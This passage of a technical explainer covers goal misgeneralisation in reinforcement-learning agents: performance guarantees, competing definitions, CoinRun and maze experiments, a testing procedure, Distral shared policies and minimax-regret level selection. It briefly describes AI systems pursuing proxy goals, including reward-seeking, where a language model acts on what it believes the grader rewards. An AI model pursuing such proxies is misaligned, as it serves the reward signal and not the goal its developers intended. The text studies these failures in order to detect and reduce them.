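3. For each task, calculate a lower bound on the true performance that is wrong with probability at most β. If the agent succeeds in 900 of 1,000 attempts and β is 0.0001, the bound is about 0.86.
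4. Count the tasks whose lower bound is below B. Call this number k.
5. Solve an equation for ε, the largest share of new tasks on which the policy might plausibly fall short of B.

In step 3, a general formula for scores between a and b subtracts (b − a)√(ln(1/β)/2m) from the observed average. It gives 0.83 for the same data, so Schnitzer and colleagues use a tighter method for tasks that end in success or failure. With only 100 attempts and the same success rate, the general formula gives 0.69.

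The equation in step 5 combines the two kinds of uncertainty. Let Bin(n, p) be the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability p. Then

P[Bin(n − k, 1 − β) ≥ K] − (1 − δ/(n + 1)) = P[Bin(n, ε) ≤ n − K]

The first term is the probability that at least K of the n − k passing bounds are valid. Requiring all of them to be valid would be too strict with hundreds of tasks, so K allows a few to be invalid. Dividing δ by n + 1 lets the evaluator try every K and keep the one that gives the strongest guarantee. The right-hand side is the probability of finding n − K or fewer failing tasks in the sample if the true share of failing tasks is ε.

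Suppose 10 of the 250 tasks have bounds below B, and β is 0.0001. The best choice is K = 238, which allows two of the 240 passing bounds to be wrong. The left-hand side is then 0.0000376, and the equation gives ε = 0.124. So with 99% confidence, the policy reaches the required performance on at least 87.6% of new tasks, well below the 96% that passed in the sample. Even if all 250 had passed, the guarantee would cover only 94.1% of new tasks, because a sample of this size can't rule out rare failures.

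More attempts at each task raise its lower bound, and more tasks reduce the uncertainty about unsampled tasks. The required numbers of attempts and tasks don't grow with the complexity of the environment. Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method on a grid world, two simulated walking robots and a navigation environment, and compared each guarantee with results from 10 million episodes. The guarantees held in every case and were usually close to the measured values.

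The guarantee is about a policy's average performance over many attempts at a new task, so a policy that meets it can still fail on a particular attempt. The sampled tasks must also be new to the policy, because its scores on tasks it trained on would tend to be too high.

The guarantee's central assumption is that new tasks come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. An evaluator who samples 250 BabyAI tasks learns how well the agent will probably do on the next BabyAI task, but nothing about WebShop. Adaptive sampling methods such as DRATS change how often each task appears, so the tasks used for the guarantee have to come from the distribution expected in use. Schnitzer and colleagues leave changes in the distribution to future work. For the mouse that trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner, a guarantee based on more mazes of that kind could be strong and correct,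 but it would not apply to mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

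## Testing which goal an agent pursues in new situations

An agent can score low in a new situation because it has lost a skill or because it is pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose two agents are trained, like the mouse, in mazes where the cheese is always in the upper right corner. They are then tested in 100 new mazes where the cheese is somewhere else, and each finds it in 20. The first agent reaches the corner in 95 mazes and gets the cheese only when it is on the way. The second gets stuck in dead ends and reaches the corner in 20. Their scores are equal, so they can be told apart only by counting how often each reaches the corner.

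### Two definitions of goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by two conditions. The agent earns low reward in the new environment, and its behaviour there looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like the output of a "device", meaning a fixed rule for reacting to observations. To compare the two explanations, they calculate how probable the agent's path τ is under each:

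p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ|R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ|d) η(d)

The first sum runs over possible reward functions R and the second over possible devices d. Each weight η measures how plausible a reward function or device is before anyone sees the path. The second condition holds if p_agt is larger than p_dev on average.

The test of the definition used scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. Any accessible square could be the goal, and a device could react only to the kind of square in front of it. In the table, a lower number means a better explanation.

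| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 |
| Gets lost after starting from a new square | 72 | 69 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |

Only the lost path looks more like a device's behaviour than an agent's. The second and fourth paths are both purposeful, so the comparison doesn't separate them, and the definition also needs the condition on reward. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that sensible weights for the possible goals are hard to choose. In their video-game experiments, they instead named a plausible proxy goal and checked whether the agent's behaviour matched it.

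*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts a model as capable of a task if it needs little tuning to perform the task well, compared with learning the task from scratch. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new situation, the model is capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal and not with the intended one.

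The definitions can classify the same behaviour differently. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and collects a coin. Suppose the coin is always at the right-hand end in training, and a tester then puts it behind the agent's starting point. If the agent runs competently to the right, Langosco and colleagues' definition counts this as goal misgeneralisation. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it depends on whether the agent could learn to turn back with a little practice. If it would have to learn leftward movement almost from scratch, this is a failure of capability rather than goal misgeneralisation.

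Shah and colleagues' definition also covers models that learn without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked what 6 was. It could do the sum, but its behaviour was consistent with a goal of asking at least one question before answering.

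### Why the training reward may not settle the goal

The argument that a correct reward can still produce the wrong goal has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Several goals fit the training reward equally well, or nearly so.
2. Training selects policies by the reward they earn in training.
3. Something other than reward must therefore settle which of these goals the agent learns. The candidates are chance and inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to learn some patterns more readily than others.

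In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) make the first premise precise. They call a training level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal, and distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls well short of the best possible performance on the intended goal.

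Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average return is within α of the best possible. If the cheese is away from the corner in one maze in 100, a policy that always goes to the corner has an average return at most 0.01 below the best. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best return can therefore produce this policy.

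The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely. The premise also depends on the training levels, which a developer can change. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels.

The second premise follows almost directly from how policy gradients work. A policy gradient uses the actions an agent took and the returns that followed, so it can't favour one of two policies that behave identically throughout training. But behaviour also depends on things other than reward. In Distral, the KL penalty favours whatever the task policies have in common, which could favour the cheese over the corner, unless the corner is what the tasks have in common. Developers could also use interpretability, the study of what a network computes, to select models that do well for the right reasons, as Shah and colleagues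 suggest.

The best evidence that chance affects which goal an agent pursues comes from Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, changing only the random seed, which determined the network's initial parameters and the training levels. They then gave each agent a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem, and most still navigated the maze well.

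Much of the agents' apparent choice between shape and colour comes from how screens encode colour. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. If it uses the green channel, a green line still resembles the yellow one. If it uses the red channel, the green line is hard to see and a yellow gem stands out. In mazes with black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one, and this preference explained 56% of the variation in their choices between a yellow gem and a red line. The explanation is incomplete because agents trained on a red line, which shows up in only one channel, also split between a yellow line and a red gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek do not know why.

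Inductive bias shows up as a pattern across many agents. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach one of 12 objects, each with one of three colours and one of four shapes. Shape usually influenced what the agents pursued later more than colour did. The cross shape had the most influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least. Each agent was trained with only one seed, so the results can't show how much chance affected any particular agent. Brown and Young also found that agents retrained on a second object kept some of their preference for the features of the first, so training history affects which goal an agent pursues, as do inductive bias and chance.

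Two parts of the same agent can learn different proxies. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent, the actor, which chose moves, learned to move right, while the critic, which estimated return, learned to value being at the wall at the end of the level. The critic gave its highest values near that wall, and whether the coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent passed through and kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, moving away from the place its critic valued most.

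### Is a goal only a description of behaviour?

Neither definition requires more of the CoinRun agent than pressing "right" and jumping over things, which "it wants to reach the end" conveniently summarises. Shah and colleagues state explicitly that the model need not represent a goal internally or desire anything. Both definitions can therefore apply even if, as a sceptic could object, the agent has no goal at all.

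Still, some summaries are better than others, because they predict what the agent will do next. Brown and Young tested this by giving each agent 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and fitting a score to every object. The model gives the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(score of A − score of B)])

If A scores 1 more than B, the agent should choose A 73% of the time. If B scores 0.5 more than C, the agent should choose B over C 62% of the time and, because the differences add up to 1.5, A over C 82% of the time. An agent with no stable preferences would not fit these predictions. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, they correctly predicted the preferred object 89.73% of the time. Training had not required the agents to be consistent about pairs of objects, since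 each training maze held only one goal.

The objection is right about what "goal" means, though it would be a mistake to conclude that any description will do. The objection also doesn't rule out looking inside the network. Brown and Young cite a 2023 study in which Mini and colleagues located circuits linked to the goals of a maze-solving agent. For most purposes, though, an agent that reliably heads for the wrong place is just as much of a problem whether or not it represents that place as a goal.

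### Five tests to copy

The table describes five tests in which a proxy goal had earned nearly as much reward as the intended goal during training. The first three come from Langosco and colleagues and the last two from Shah and colleagues.

| Environment | Training | New situation | Intended goal | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Collect the coin | Move right |
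| Maze with objects | A yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Reach the line | Reach the yellow object |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Open chests | Collect keys |
| Monster gridworld | Episodes of 25 steps | Episodes of 200 steps | Collect apples and avoid monsters | Collect shields as well as apples |
| Coloured spheres | Partner visits the spheres in the right order | Partner visits them in a wrong order | Visit the spheres in the right order | Follow the partner |

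In CoinRun, the agent usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. But it sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its raw score should be compared with a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a similar agent, which got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A simple script that cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the small difference to the agent's skill at dodging enemies and obstacles. Shah and colleagues used a neater control in their own replication: they made the coin invisible. The agent's reward hardly changed, so it had not been steering towards the coin.

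In the maze with objects, the agent went to the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designers intended, because "reach the line" and "reach the yellow thing" describe the training task equally well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found that the game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which erased the line about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. In many mazes, the agent may therefore have gone to the only object it could see. In the researchers' simplified version, a five-by-five maze with larger objects, most agents still preferred the gem to the red line, so the finding holds, but the 89% isn't a reliable measure of that preference.

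In the keys-and-chests task, collecting keys is a proxy goal that is useful only up to a point. Each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns a reward. When keys are scarce, an agent that collects every key does well. With six keys and three chests, it needs only three keys, but Langosco and colleagues' agent went out of its way to collect the rest before opening the last chest. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it encountered them more often than rewards.

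In the monster gridworld, longer episodes can create a new situation without any change to the map. The agent gets +1 for an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so collecting shields makes sense. Later, the agent has often destroyed all the monsters, and shields are useless. The agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields anyway and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. It did not ignore apples, so its goal lay somewhere between the intended one and an unconditional preference for shields. A tester who varies only the starting conditions would miss this situation, because it arises from the agent's own success in destroying monsters.

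In the last test, the agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at first. In training, a partner demonstrated the right order. When Shah and colleagues substituted a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed it and scored far worse than a policy that moved at random. The agent's parameters no longer changed in response to reward, but it received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to detect the mistake. For comparison, the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. This loss of skill lowered its score less than following the wrong partner did, because an agent that does nothing usually scores about zero.

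Shah and colleagues came across the partner example in an existing agent, but they and Langosco's team designed most of the others to produce goal misgeneralisation. These tests therefore show that it can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

### A testing procedure

The same steps work for most agents that act in an environment.

1. Write down the intended goal and its rivals. Look for anything that stayed fixed in training, such as a location, a colour, the ratio of two objects, the length of an episode or the behaviour of a partner. Include anything that usually comes just before a reward. For language models, one rival is reward-seeking, in which the model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.
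2. Build situations in which the goals require different actions. Moving the cheese isn't enough if it still lies on the only route to the corner. Check the observations as the agent receives them, to make sure that both objects are visible.
3. Score each goal separately. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured a return for reaching the cheese and another for reaching the corner for the first time.
4. Confirm that the skill is intact. Test the agent on new levels where the goals agree, and record how long it takes to get anywhere. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's trained agents took about 4 steps to reach an object, while a random agent took 96. To meet Shah and colleagues' definition, also retrain a copy briefly on the intended goal and compare it with an agent that starts from scratch.
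5. Measure accidental success. With an invisible object in the maze, Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agent stepped on it about 20% of the time on its way to the line. An agent that cares about only one of two objects will therefore reach that one first in about 80% of episodes, not 100%.
6. Repeat the whole training run with different seeds, and report every agent as well as the average.

Once the tester has allowed for accidental success, the two scores from step 3 separate the cases that a single score confuses.

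| Intended goal | Proxy goal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The intended goal carried over |
| Low | High | The skill carried over with the proxy goal |
| Low | Low | The skill was lost, or the agent has a goal that nobody listed |
| High | High | The situation doesn't separate the goals |

Step 4 helps with the third row. If the agent does well where the goals agree and moves purposefully where they don't, the tester should look for another goal. Langosco and colleagues did this with the permeable wall, which let them distinguish "move right" from "go to the wall" when moving the coin could not.

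The rarer the outcome a test needs to detect, the more training seeds it requires. Suppose one training run in ten produces an agent with the wrong goal. Ten runs would have a 65% chance of producing at least one such agent, and 29 runs would have a 95% chance. Of the 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, one remained highly capable while strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line. If that is the true rate, ten runs would have about a 2% chance of producing such an agent, and a 95% chance would take about 1,500 runs. Shah and colleagues discarded the best and worst of the ten seeds for each version of their monster gridworld agent. This makes the average more stable, but a test for unusual goals should include those seeds.

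### Testing a shared policy and its task policies

There appears to be no published test of goal misgeneralisation in Distral or a similar agent. The procedure would apply to such agents, but a tester would have to run it separately on the shared policy and each task policy, because different policies can lead an agent to pursue different goals.

A two-column network trained on several mazes, all with cheese in the upper right corner, can be tested by moving the cheese. At one junction, right leads to the corner and left leads to the cheese. If the shared policy goes right with probability 0.881, its log-odds of going right are 2. With α = 0.5, it adds 1 to each task policy's log-odds of going right. If a task's own column subtracts 0.4, the total is 0.6 and the task policy goes right 65% of the time. If the column subtracts 3, the total is −2 and the task policy goes right 12% of the time.

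In the second case, the task policy passes the test but the shared policy fails it. This may not matter to a developer who deploys only the task policy. But using the shared policy to guide training on a new task would pass on the preference for the corner, which the new task's column would have to learn to overcome.

Teh and colleagues gave the shared policy no task label, so if the tasks have different goals that only a label would reveal, the policy has no single intended goal. The test makes sense when the goal is visible and common to all tasks, like the cheese. The shared policy may also act more randomly than the task policies, so a low score on both goals could reflect random actions rather than lost skill. Its action probabilities at junctions are therefore more informative than whether it reaches a goal.

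Two comparisons would show whether sharing spreads a proxy goal. One is to train agents on the same tasks with α = 0, which removes the shared policy's influence. If the agents prefer the corner just as strongly, sharing didn't cause the preference. The other is to keep the cheese in the corner in seven tasks and vary its position in the eighth. An agent trained on the eighth task alone should learn to follow the cheese, so any preference for the corner that appears only with sharing must have come from the other seven tasks.

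The nearest published experiment tested which inputs agents rely on rather than which goals they pursue. In *Neural Distillation as a State Representation Bottleneck in Reinforcement Learning*, Guillet, Wilson and colleagues (2022) trained one expert on each of 12 versions of a pendulum-balancing task. Each expert received the three numbers that describe the pendulum, along with 27 others that were redundant, noisy or meaningless. Many of the redundant numbers were mixtures of the true three that changed from version to version, and the experts relied on some of these mixtures. A student distilled from all 12 experts relied almost entirely on the three true inputs, and distilling from four experts was enough to produce most of this effect.

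This is encouraging for shared policies, but the distillation ran only from experts to student, and every version had the same goal of keeping the pendulum upright. The mixtures that misled individual experts could not serve as a common rule because they meant something different in each version. But "go to the corner" means the same thing in every training maze, so distillation would have no such inconsistency to filter out.

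## Choosing training tasks and their order

If an agent trains in mazes where the cheese is always in the same corner, its shared policy can learn a preference for that corner and carry it over to new tasks. How much this matters depends on which tasks the developer chooses, how often the agent practises each one and, when training has stages, which tasks come first.

### How much reward it takes to cancel a habit

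The strength of an inherited habit follows from the formula that Teh and colleagues give for the best task policy in Distral. With two actions, the task policy's log-odds are α times the shared policy's log-odds plus β times the value gap between the actions. If the shared policy favours one action and the task's own rewards favour the other, the two terms cancel when

value gap = (α/β) × log-odds in the shared policy

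Suppose the shared policy goes right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1, so its log-odds of going right are ln 9, or 2.20. With α = 0.5 and β = 5, the task policy goes left at least half the time only if left's value is at least 0.22 higher than right's.

That is a lot in the two-room maze. A step in the wrong direction along the corridor costs the agent two moves, one away from the goal and one back. Three moves from the goal, this makes the right choice worth 0.26 more than the wrong one, but ten moves away the difference is only 0.18. If the goal is on the left, an agent that knows these values goes left 54% of the time from three moves away and 45% of the time from ten. The reward outweighs the habit only within five moves of the goal. (These values leave out the effect of the penalties on later steps, so the figures are approximate.)

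When the new task gives no reward signal, as at the start of every new task with sparse rewards, the value gap is zero and the agent's choice depends only on its habit. The odds of going right are then 9 to the power 0.5, or 3 to 1, so the agent goes right 75% of the time although nothing in the task favours that direction. β has no effect on this figure.

The refitted shared policy averages the task policies, so the strength of the habit depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose the agent visits eight tasks equally often, and each task policy has a 0.9 probability of choosing the direction that its own training rewarded.

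| Tasks that rewarded going right | Shared probability of going right | Value gap needed to cancel the habit | Probability of going right with no reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 75% |
| 7 of 8 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 67% |
| 6 of 8 | 0.7 | 0.08 | 60% |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |

Sharing a policy across tasks averages out proxies that differ between tasks and strengthens a proxy that all the tasks have in common. Likewise, if the intended goal is the cheese, and only the cheese reliably predicts reward across the tasks, the shared policy will favour it.

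No published experiment has tested this derivation, which assumes that the agent's action values are correct. They rarely are early in training. Further training can also override the habit. With α = 0.5, the agent still goes left a quarter of the time, so it will probably find a reward there. Once left is worth 1 more than right, it goes left 98% of the time.

The required gap also depends on settings that vary widely. Teh and colleagues used α = 0.5 and β = 5 only in separate experiments. For their grid maze, they used β = 5 with no entropy term, which doubles the gap to 0.44. For their three-dimensional tasks, they used α = 0.5 with a much larger β, so a gap of between 0.0003 and 0.003 would be enough. In those tasks, the habit would matter mainly before the agent found any reward.

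### Variety in layouts and variety in goals

Adding training levels weakens a common proxy only if the proxy fails in some of them. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 generated levels with different obstacles and enemies, in all of which the coin was at the right-hand end. The agents learned to handle unfamiliar levels but not to seek out the coin. Langosco and colleagues list varied layouts as a precondition for goal misgeneralisation, since an agent trained on too few layouts tends to memorise sequences of moves and has no general skill to direct at the wrong goal.

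Moving the coin to a random place in 2% of the training levels made the agent much less likely to reach the end of a level while missing a moved coin, and moving it more often helped further. The researchers measured this failure separately from dying or getting stuck in ordinary levels, so they could tell that the change had affected the agent's goal and not just its ability to finish levels.

The maze result was less encouraging. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a square region in the upper right corner and varied the region's width from 1 to 16. As the region grew, agents found cheese in other parts of the maze more often, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

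The difference is probably due to how much reward the proxy loses. If the region is small, an agent that goes to the corner ends up close to the cheese, so "go to the upper right and look around" still works in nearly every training maze. In CoinRun, a randomly placed coin may be somewhere the agent would never pass on its way to the right. A few levels where the proxy fails badly may therefore help more than many where it is slightly off, but the two experiments used different games and can't settle this.

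The 2% threshold does not hold in every environment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built similar mazes and found that ordinary training produced agents that went to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of levels. In another of their environments, the cheese usually sits on a dish, which is the proxy goal, and separating the two in 1% of levels was enough.

How easy the proxy is to learn also affects which goal the agent pursues. In the dish environment, the agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, and the researchers could repeat the dish's position across many grids while showing the cheese's position in only one. When each had one grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even with few levels that separated the dish from the cheese. Extra copies of the dish's position made agents trained this way much more likely to pursue the dish. A developer therefore needs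 some idea of how prominent the proxy is to the network before choosing the share of unusual levels.

### Minimax regret

Varying the right thing by hand requires someone to guess the proxy in advance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead propose to let an adversary, a second process that chooses the training levels, look for levels where the agent does much worse than it could. The shortfall is called regret. For a policy π in a level θ, it is

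G(π;θ) = max_{π′} V(π′;θ) − V(π;θ)

where V is the expected return for the intended goal and the maximum is the best return any policy could achieve in that level. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose worst case is least bad:

min_π max_Λ G(π;Λ)

Λ is a distribution over levels, and the adversary chooses the distribution that gives the current policy the most regret. DRATS similarly gives more practice to tasks where the agent is furthest below its target, but it works with a fixed list of tasks, while the adversary searches a large space of levels.

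The argument for the method depends on "distinguishing levels", where an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still get a much lower return than the best possible for the intended goal.

According to the first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training can get within ε of the best average return and still produce an agent that pursues the proxy, if at most a share ε of the training levels are distinguishing. The theorem also shows that if this agent falls more than C short of the best return in each distinguishing level, and these levels make up a share ρ of the situations it meets later, its average return there is more than ρ × C below the best.

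For example, suppose the best possible return is 0.9 in every level. A policy that always pursues the proxy gets 0.9 in non-distinguishing levels and 0.2 in distinguishing ones. If 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, its average return is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.893. This is only 0.007 below the best, so ordinary training may not rule the policy out. If 90% of the later levels are distinguishing, its average falls to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, which is 0.63 below the best.

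Minimax regret training would rule out the same policy. The adversary can choose distinguishing levels every time, however rare they are in the original mixture, and the policy's regret is then 0.7.

The second theorem makes this general. A policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret achieves a return within ε of the best under any distribution of levels. The proof is short:

1. The agent can see which level it is in, so one policy can in principle act optimally in all of them. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero.
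2. A policy within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε, whichever distribution the adversary picks.
3. The later situations are one of the distributions the adversary could have picked, so regret there is also at most ε.

No step in the argument depends on the proxy, so the guarantee covers proxies nobody has thought of. If the agent can't see everything about the level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee weakens by that amount. It also weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of finding the worst distribution.

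An adversary that chooses the levels with the lowest return may choose impossible ones. A maze with the cheese walled off gives every policy a return of zero, so this adversary would select it, even though its regret is also zero because no policy could do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this approach, and for most training mixtures the adversary filled about 80% of its collection with unsolvable mazes. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes.

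### What happened in training

The theorems assume that training comes close to the minimum worst-case regret, which real methods may not do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three methods:

- Domain randomisation is ordinary training on levels drawn from a fixed mixture.
- Robust prioritised level replay (PLR) keeps a collection of 4,096 levels. It draws new levels from the same mixture, estimates the agent's regret in each, keeps those with the highest regret and trains only on the collection.
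- ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the levels it has just used and keeps the edited versions with high regret. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point but could not move the cheese.

The last two need an estimate of regret. One estimate subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has achieved there. The other calculates the best possible return exactly with a path-finding algorithm, which works only because the mazes are small.

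The researchers used the corner maze, the dish maze and a version of the keys-and-chests game. In this version, ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the agents almost entirely on distinguishing levels.

| Method | Estimate of best return | Result |
|---|---|---|
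| Domain randomisation | None needed | Pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels were distinguishing, or 1% in the dish maze |
| PLR | Highest so far | Learned the intended goal at 1% in the corner maze; the least robust regret-based method overall |
| PLR | Exact | Learned the intended goal at 1% in the corner maze |
| ACCEL | Highest so far | Learned the intended goal at 1% in the corner maze; did worse than domain randomisation with keys and chests |
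| ACCEL | Exact | Robust in all three environments at every share above zero, down to 0.001% |

Agents that failed still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal, so they had kept their skill. In most cases, the adversaries also worked as intended and chose distinguishing levels far more often than they appeared in the original mixture.

The failure with keys and chests came from how regret was estimated. When chests are scarce, an agent rarely achieves a high return by luck, so its highest return so far is well below what is possible. Its estimated regret is therefore small in the levels where it has most to learn. ACCEL seems to have been affected more than PLR because the misleading estimate had more influence on its choice of levels.

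When the training mixture contained no distinguishing levels, none of the methods in the table could find any. A further version of ACCEL, whose edits could move the cheese, learned the intended goal even from such a mixture. The adversary can increase the share of rare levels in training, but only if the generator can produce them.

Training for longer helped less than choosing better levels. In the dish maze, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, domain randomisation gradually stopped producing agents that pursued the dish, but only after more than 200 million steps. When the share was lower, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomisation did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. However, the regret-based methods took about twice as long to run per training step, because they also play levels just to estimate regret. Some of their agents still failed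 to go to the cheese from certain positions in a maze.

### Whether the assumptions hold elsewhere

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the developer can train in distinguishing levels once the method has identified them, and that the reward in those levels is correct. Both assumptions hold in a maze, where a program can put the cheese anywhere and check whether the mouse has reached it.

They are harder to satisfy together in richer environments. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes systems that write new environments as code. It also describes ZeroGUI, in which a vision-language model invents tasks for a computer interface and judges success from screenshots. These methods make it easier to generate unusual situations, but a reward estimated by a model could be wrong in such situations. An adversary that looks for high regret would then train the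 agent heavily on the wrong reward.

Estimating regret is also difficult outside small mazes. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that calculating exact regret requires the optimal policy, which is what training is meant to produce. PAIRED, the 2020 method that introduced regret-based level design, trains a second agent alongside the first and estimates regret as the difference between their returns. Other methods use the agent's own past returns or prediction errors. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels and that the problem worsens in larger environments. Their replacement estimate did better, though they aimed to improve performance in new levels and did not focus on goals.

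*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses "learnability" instead of regret to choose levels, favouring those the agent solves some of the time but hasn't mastered. Learnability is easier to measure, but it could miss distinguishing levels. An agent that always goes to the corner almost never gets cheese placed elsewhere, so those mazes would look too hard to be worth practising. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think learnability might still help if it brings in enough distinguishing levels, but note that nobody had studied its effect on goal misgeneralisation.

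Distral's shared policy is a visit-weighted average, so the share of practice each task gets would matter as well as the list of tasks. If one of eight tasks rewards going left and accounts for an eighth of the visits, the shared policy still goes right with probability 0.8. If an adversary gives that task half the visits, the probability falls to 0.5 and the habit of going right disappears. These probabilities follow from the averaging formula, and no published experiment appears to combine Distral with minimax regret.

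### Which goals persist from one stage to the next

When training happens in stages, the order of the tasks can affect the goal an agent learns as well as its skill. The most detailed evidence comes from Brown and Young, who trained maze agents to reach coloured shapes. They trained one agent on each of the 12 objects, then retrained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second goal, which produced another 96 agents. Every stage lasted 3 million steps.

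The 276 pairs of objects used to test all 108 agents included colours and shapes that had never appeared in training. If agents pursued only what they had last been trained to reach, the first stage of training would have made no difference. If they had learned nothing beyond their exact goal, their choices between unfamiliar objects would have been erratic.

The agents' preferences were consistent enough for object scores to predict 89.73% of them on held-out pairs. This figure is an average over a larger group of 298 agents, including 190 others, most of which trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. Shape usually counted for more than colour, whereas colour counted for more in the maze used by Langosco and colleagues, where the agent chose a yellow gem over a red line.

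Agents trained in two stages, on one goal and then another, kept a preference for the first goal's features. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. This happened whether or not the two goals had a feature in common.

A feature that appeared in both goals became more attractive than one that appeared only in the second, and it prevented the agent from learning much about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but it cared far less about crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. This is probably because the first agent already went to red things, so it could earn most of the reward in the second stage without learning anything about the cross. For the same reason, some agents' rewards did not dip when the goal changed.

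The order of the goals mattered when they shared a feature. Agents that met crosses in the second goal were often much less attracted to them than agents that met them in the first. When the goals had nothing in common, reversing their order had no strong effect.

### A model of how preferences form

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model they call latent policy gradients, which predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. The model replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers that change during simulated training.

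1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each of four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for red and a 1 for cross.
2. Give the object the value v = φ · Sw. Here w is the list of ten changing numbers, and S is a fixed table that sets how quickly the agent learns each feature and how far it confuses one with another.
3. Turn values into choices. With one object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability P = exp(v)/(1 + exp(v)). With two objects, the probability of reaching the first is exp(v₁)/(1 + exp(v₁) + exp(v₂)). The 1 stands for reaching neither.
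4. Simulate the first stage by adjusting w in 100 small steps to increase P + τh(P) for the training goal. The second term is an entropy bonus, which stops P from reaching 1.
5. Start the second stage from the w that the first stage produced.
6. Compare the predicted choices with those of the real agents, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the KL divergence between them.

Without a second object in the maze, the gradient in step 4 is

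(1 − τv) P(1 − P) Sᵀφ

It becomes zero when v = 1/τ, so each stage raises the value of its goal to the same target. This increase is divided among the goal's features, and it is smaller if earlier training has already given the goal some value.

A simplified case shows how this reproduces the experiments. Suppose the agent learns all features equally quickly and confuses none of them, so an object's value is the sum of one number for its colour and one for its shape. All the numbers start at zero, and τ is 0.5, which makes the target 2. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross is then already worth 1, so a second stage of training on red crosses adds only the remaining 1, with 0.5 going to red and 0.5 to cross.

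| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
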